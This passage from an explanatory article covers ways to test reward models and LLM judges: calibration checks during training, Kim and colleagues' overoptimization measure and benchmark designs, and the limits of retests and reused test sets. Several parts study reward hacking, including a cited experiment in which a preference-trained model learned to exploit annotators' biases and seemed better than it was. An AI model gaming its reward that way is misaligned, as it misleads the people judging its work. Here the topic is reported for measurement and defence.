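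In the trial, Agnihotri and Kapoor also logged whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was correct, so they could check the judges on the policy's own answers as the policy changed. The better judge's calibration error was 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for the other. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it.

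This result didn't hold for harder problems. When the researchers trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the better judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy gained 1.9 points, while one trained on the correct answers gained 3.1. The reward in this trial also included partial credit for correct steps, so the two trials differ in more than difficulty.

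### Can a fixed benchmark replace the trial?

Developers still rely heavily on fixed benchmarks. For example, in October 2026 Li and colleagues compared their new judges with rival methods on seven of them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) investigates what kind of benchmark best predicts how a reward model will behave under optimization.

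They first defined a degree of overoptimization for best-of-n. They fit one curve for the true standard, $f(x)$, and one for the reward model under test, $g(x)$, where $x$, the square root of the KL divergence, grows with the number of answers drawn. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves as a fraction of the area under the true one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

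A value of zero means the curves coincide. If the area under the true curve is 10 and the area between the curves is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.2.

Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ for 14 reward models on maths problems, with up to 1,024 answers per problem. It was strongly related to the results of both best-of-64 and PPO, and accounted for more than 70% of the variation in PPO results between reward models. The PPO result is better evidence because $\gamma$ itself comes from best-of-n, which makes its relationship with best-of-64 unsurprising.

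Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so the researchers looked for a test that would predict $\gamma$ with less computation. They compared 16 designs. The table shows six of them and how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each explained for one of the two policies.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | What the reward model must do | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
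| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | Rank the pair correctly | 3% |
| One, written by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | Rank the pair correctly | 82% |
| One, written by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | Score the correct answer highest | 21% |
| One, written by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | Score the correct answer highest | 92% |
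| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Score every correct answer above every wrong one | 94% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | Rank as many of the nine pairs correctly as possible | 89% |

The original RewardBench used the first design for maths. Its human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model's score could depend on how it treats length. The better designs had several comparisons per problem, using correct and wrong answers that were similar in style and came from many models.

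The design that best predicts $\gamma$ may not best predict training results. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. With so few reward models, chance could account for that difference. Kim and colleagues still have good reason for caution, because $\gamma$ depends on the optimization method and its settings. They warn that a benchmark tuned to match $\gamma$ perfectly may work only for those settings, and they recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as the target.

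Using answers from many models suits a public benchmark, which has to work for developers with different policies. A developer testing a reward model for one policy should still include that policy's own answers.

### What new judgments can miss

The retest of best-of-16 covers only one policy and one strength of optimization, so it can't rule out a rare, high-scoring error that would appear only among 1,000 answers. Developers can have people judge the answers picked from sets of 4, 16 and 64 to see whether quality keeps improving as the sets grow, and repeat the test at several points during reinforcement learning. A short trial can also end too early. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a trial that stopped when one policy's rating peaked would have missed the rating's later collapse.

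New labels don't help if the new annotators make the same mistakes as those who labelled the training data. Annotators who don't check facts may prefer a confident answer naming Jacob Zuma in the retest, just as they did in the training data. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which a model trained on human preferences learned to exploit biases in people's judgments, so it seemed better to them than it was. Annotators with more time and reference materials would catch some of these errors, and questions with checkable answers would catch others.

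A marketing retest has a similar weakness, because new respondents may overstate what they would pay by as much as the original respondents did. A delayed task that resembles shopping and has real consequences is closer to a purchase.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tries 20 reward models on the same 200 prompts, and each has a true win rate of 66%. Chance moves each result by about 3 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to win about 72% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse again, with reward models in place of answers. On new prompts, that model's expected win rate would still be 66%.

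Public benchmarks are especially prone to overfitting because many teams use them to choose between models. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, suggest that high benchmark scores may partly reflect this. They tested reward models on altered versions of benchmark inputs and trained more robust ones. Answers from alignment with the robust models won up to 59% of comparisons with answers from alignment with an ordinary reward model. A developer can guard against overfitting by setting some prompts aside and using them only once, after choosing the reward model and the strength of optimization.
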